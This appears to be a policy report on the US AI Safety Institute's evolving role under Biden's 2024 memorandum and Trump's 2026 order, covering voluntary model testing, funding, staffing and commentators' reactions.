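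Transformer concluded that the NIST center's evaluations had little influence on a dispute over Anthropic's newest models. Soon after Trump signed the June order, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security used its export control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center. Kelly had named the same bureau in 2024 as the one with regulatory authority. The NIST center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer attributed the outcome to a contest among people close to the President, including the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff.

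The White House then dealt with developers directly. On 3 August an official said the administration had settled the details of its voluntary cyber tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic to discuss them the next day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the week before. The official did not explain how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results. The administration also did not disclose the framework document or its starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what role, if any, the center has in the framework.

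By October the White House had also launched a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI) to carry out a voluntary accord with six frontier developers. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards under the plan.

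The center also adopted the new vocabulary in its name, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, two former officials said on condition of anonymity that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article also said the center had stopped publishing its research.

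No single office now clearly does what Biden asked of the institute. The center has the testing staff and the agreements with companies, and Lutnick designated it as their contact. The NSA decides which models' hacking capabilities count as dangerous, and the White House conducts the talks that matter most to developers.

Since July the center has also had no permanent head. Arvind Raman, Locascio's successor as director of NIST, is its acting director. Biden addressed his instructions to the institute and left Locascio's office out of them, but the June order requires other agencies to consult Raman.

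## What commentators made of the institute's larger role

Most groups that commented on the institute's new role in October 2024 welcomed it. Many of them had spent the summer and autumn asking Congress to establish the institute in law so that a president could not cancel it.

### A charter without a statute

A senior Biden official called the memorandum "a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute". CSIS, quoting the remark, wrote that the official "went so far as to say" it. *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024), published by the law firm Fenwick the day after the signing, refers to the institute's "coronation". *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, says the memorandum "formally authorizes" the AI Safety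 Institute as the government's contact for AI evaluations.

Congress usually authorises an office by passing a law that establishes it and sets out its powers and funding. Biden's memorandum could not authorise the institute in this way, and any later president could withdraw the memorandum. MeriTalk reported that the Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal the executive order behind the institute. Even if the memorandum survived, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thought that carrying it out would require "a sustained push from the very top over many years".

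The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, led the campaign for a statute. On 29 July 2024 they sent congressional leaders a letter with more than 45 signers (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). That week the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill from the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young that would have written the institute into law. The House Science Committee advanced its own version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act.

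ITI and ARI (2024) wrote again on 21 October, three days before Biden signed the memorandum, and asked Congress to agree on a final bill by the end of the year. They warned that the United States would otherwise "risk letting other countries write the rules". Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the letter, as did the defence contractors Lockheed Martin and Palantir and groups that wanted much stricter oversight of those companies, including the Center for AI Policy. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the legislation "the single most important AI policy lawmakers can pass" that year.

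That is an unusually broad coalition, but the bills required little of anyone. Cantwell described hers as a way to promote voluntary standards. Companies could support it as an alternative to regulation, and safety groups could support it as a first step towards regulation.

The bills also differed from the memorandum on who would be in charge. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) shows that the House bill made the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, a title Locascio also held, responsible for setting up the institute. The Senate bill gave the job to "the Director", presumably the director of NIST, though the drafters did not specify. Either bill would have given Locascio's successors a formal responsibility that the memorandum's section on testing left out.

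Congress passed neither bill. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a new one, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would establish the office in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte was also drafting a broader bill that would do the same and override many state AI laws, which could make it harder to pass. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported in September that some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards.

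The people who wanted a statute were right to doubt the memorandum, since Trump cancelled it after nineteen months. The office remained after that, probably because Lutnick had chosen to keep it.

### A single contact for developers

Industry groups endorsed the contact role most clearly. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) supported the decision to "formally designate" the institute as the government's contact on frontier model safety. He said the function belonged in the federal government and asked that it receive the "necessary resources and authorities." In FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*, ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised the memorandum for highlighting the institute's role and urged officials to draw on industry's expertise.

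Companies had an obvious interest in this arrangement, since a developer would rather explain its model once, to a civilian office that cannot fine it, than several times to agencies with different demands. Praise from trade groups is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement would make anyone safer, though the companies' interest doesn't make it a bad one. The Future of Life Institute had no such commercial interest, and its policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry also commended the decision to empower the AI Safety Institute.

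Other commentators wanted forms of contact that the institute could not provide. *IST Experts Weigh in on President Biden's Artificial Intelligence National Security Memorandum* (2024), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked the next administration to keep several parts of the memorandum, including its assessments of high-risk uses of frontier AI, but took no position on having a single point of contact. IST's experts said that many AI companies, particularly young ones, do not fully understand foreign espionage, and they wanted the FBI to deal directly with organisations at critical points in the AI supply chain.

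Senator Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, asked for "a clearer strategy to engage the private sector" on threats to that supply chain. Chilukuri thought the problem went beyond communication. He said private companies were advancing the frontier and governing themselves, while selling products with large security implications mostly to other private companies and foreign governments. He called for "a new model of cogovernance, cooperation, and information-sharing".

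None of this conflicts with the institute's actual role, which covered only model testing and risk findings.

OpenAI still wanted a single federal contact after Biden left office. Its vice president Chris Lehane said in March 2025 that the institute could be the main contact, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On 3 June 2026, one day after Trump gave the NSA the central decision on models with strong hacking abilities, the company published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed making the center the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety".

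The idea of a primary government contact for AI developers lasted longer than the memorandum. Lutnick adopted it in 2025, and at least one leading developer still wanted it a year later. In practice, though, developers had several contacts again by August 2026, when the White House was discussing cyber tests with them directly.

### Voluntary tests, money and staff

Chaudhry qualified his praise, saying the government should "move from voluntary commitments toward compulsory requirements" whoever won the election. A voluntary system depends most on the company with the most to lose from a bad result, and that company is free to decline to take part.

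Other commentators preferred a voluntary system. The R Street Institute, a think tank, noted the institute's "expanded responsibilities" and approved of the memorandum's attempt to avoid "overregulation and bureaucratic delays". Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, wrote in early 2025 that the institute's lack of regulatory power removed most of his concerns about it. He argued in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the government needed to know what dangerous things a model could do, even if no rules followed.

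Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) made a commercial case for testing, arguing that rushing untrustworthy models to market without adequate review would scare customers away. If that is right, developers have their own reason to cooperate. But customers mostly care whether a product works, and a model that works well for them can also help someone else make a weapon.

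Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024) pointed out in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development* that the memorandum defines AI safety and AI security but not "AI trustworthiness", one of the things the institute had to test for. They thought the omission left each agency to set its own minimum standard.

Money was a more immediate problem. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said on the day of the signing that he wanted Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements and had received "strong bipartisan signals of support". The institute then had up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024. Budget slides from NIST (2024) show that this came out of the budget for the agency's research programmes, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million.

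Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) that continued underfunding would force NIST to choose between employees' safety and its core research. By NIST's figures, the steepest cut was to funding for its own facilities, which fell by about a third, from $130 million to $88 million. Research funding fell by just under 4%, or nearly 5% if the institute took its full $10 million.

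Biden had asked for much more, requesting $50 million for the institute in fiscal year 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). In April 2024 more than 80 organisations, companies and universities urged Congress to fund NIST's AI request in full, in a letter publicised by the Federation of American Scientists (2024). Congress instead extended the 2024 arrangement until September 2025, according to Public Knowledge (2025). For 2026 it again provided up to $10 million. The institute's regular funding therefore did not grow after Biden gave it the new duties.

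Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. He called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed, Roll Call reported. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

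The institute's staff were also in a weak position because virtually all of them were still in the probationary period for new federal employees, when they are much easier to dismiss. On Trump's first day, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing such employees, but it later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals. Ball thought the original suggestion could have ended the institute, whose technical talent he described as outstanding.

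Secret information was the remaining gap, particularly for biological weapons. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) shows how much of the work belonged to others, though it does not assess the institute. Besides the classified tests, several departments had to support tools for screening both synthetic DNA orders and work sent to automated laboratories. White House offices had 540 days to help write guidance on biological research done by computer.

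Even specialists could get this division wrong. Parrish and her co-authors wrote that testing for chemical and biological threats was Homeland Security's responsibility, but in fact no single agency led that work.

The warnings about money proved correct, as the center had to supplement its 2026 funding with a loan. Access to secret settings improved because the May 2026 agreements allowed classified testing. Several leading developers kept supplying models voluntarily, which a sceptic might not have predicted in 2024. It is still unclear what a developer would do if it expected the center to find something that would delay a profitable release.

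### Security work in a standards agency

The usual argument for NIST was that companies trusted it. A July letter promoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2024) argued that the agency had no regulatory authority and had long worked with the private sector. Locascio described NIST's relations with industry in much the same way that December.

Some Republicans agreed. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a co-leader of the Senate AI Caucus, told Bloomberg Government in December 2024 that NIST served every part of government. He thought it might be "one of the more efficient ways to actually deliver those technical services". The caucus's Democratic leader, Martin Heinrich, thought senators largely agreed that NIST's role mattered. Ball said the agency had many supporters in both parties.

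At the committee vote in July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected that the Senate bill would write into law "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials" and people from big technology companies. Kelly had come from the White House, but "radical" is a poor description of the institute's narrow draft guidance from that month. By December, Cruz was about to become chairman of the Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST.

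Ball explained the hostility differently. He called the Biden administration's idea of AI safety "hopelessly broad", because it covered everything from biased algorithms to human extinction. In his view, many Republicans had come to see the whole subject as a progressive cause. He found no sign of this in the institute's own publications and thought the description fit NIST better, citing the attention to bias in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. If he was right, security testing posed little danger to NIST's reputation, and the institute was more likely to suffer from its association with NIST.

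Civil society groups had the opposite worry, that the institute would define safety too narrowly. Seven months before the memorandum, they sent Raimondo a letter asking her to make sure NIST's work covered "the entire range of algorithmic harms" (Center for Democracy & Technology, *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future*, 2024). Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) lists the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the AI Now Institute and Public Citizen among the signers, and presents the letter as a response to a focus on speculative "existential" risks. Oduro (2024) made the same point that September in *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short*.

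Some participants in a discussion with the institute wanted it to study harms from AI systems already in use, such as failures in water supply systems and biased language models (Institute for Advanced Study, *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders*, 2024). They argued that such harms could grow into larger risks if nobody dealt with them. That is a good reason not to treat bias and security as separate subjects, although a small testing office would still have to choose what to study first.

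These groups were not responding to the memorandum, which mentioned civil rights but set no deadline for related testing. The ACLU's Patrick Toomey did respond to it, saying that security agencies "must not be left to police themselves". His complaint was about those agencies' use of AI on people in the United States, though it can be mistaken for a criticism of the institute's testing role.

The fear of a narrower agenda came true in June 2025, when Lutnick left civil rights off his list of the center's tasks. The memorandum was probably not the main cause, since Britain made a similar change. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* noted that Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

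Commentators still disagree about whether security testing belongs at NIST. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a June 2026 commentary he wrote with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, contrasted Biden's reliance on "a civilian standards body" with Trump's decision to bring testing inside the security agencies. He thought agencies that depend on privately built AI need their own means of checking it, written into their contracts. This argument is sound, but it covers only systems the government buys.

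Trump's June order favoured the security agencies on cyber threats. Three weeks later, the House committee voted unanimously to keep a testing center with "security" in its name at NIST.
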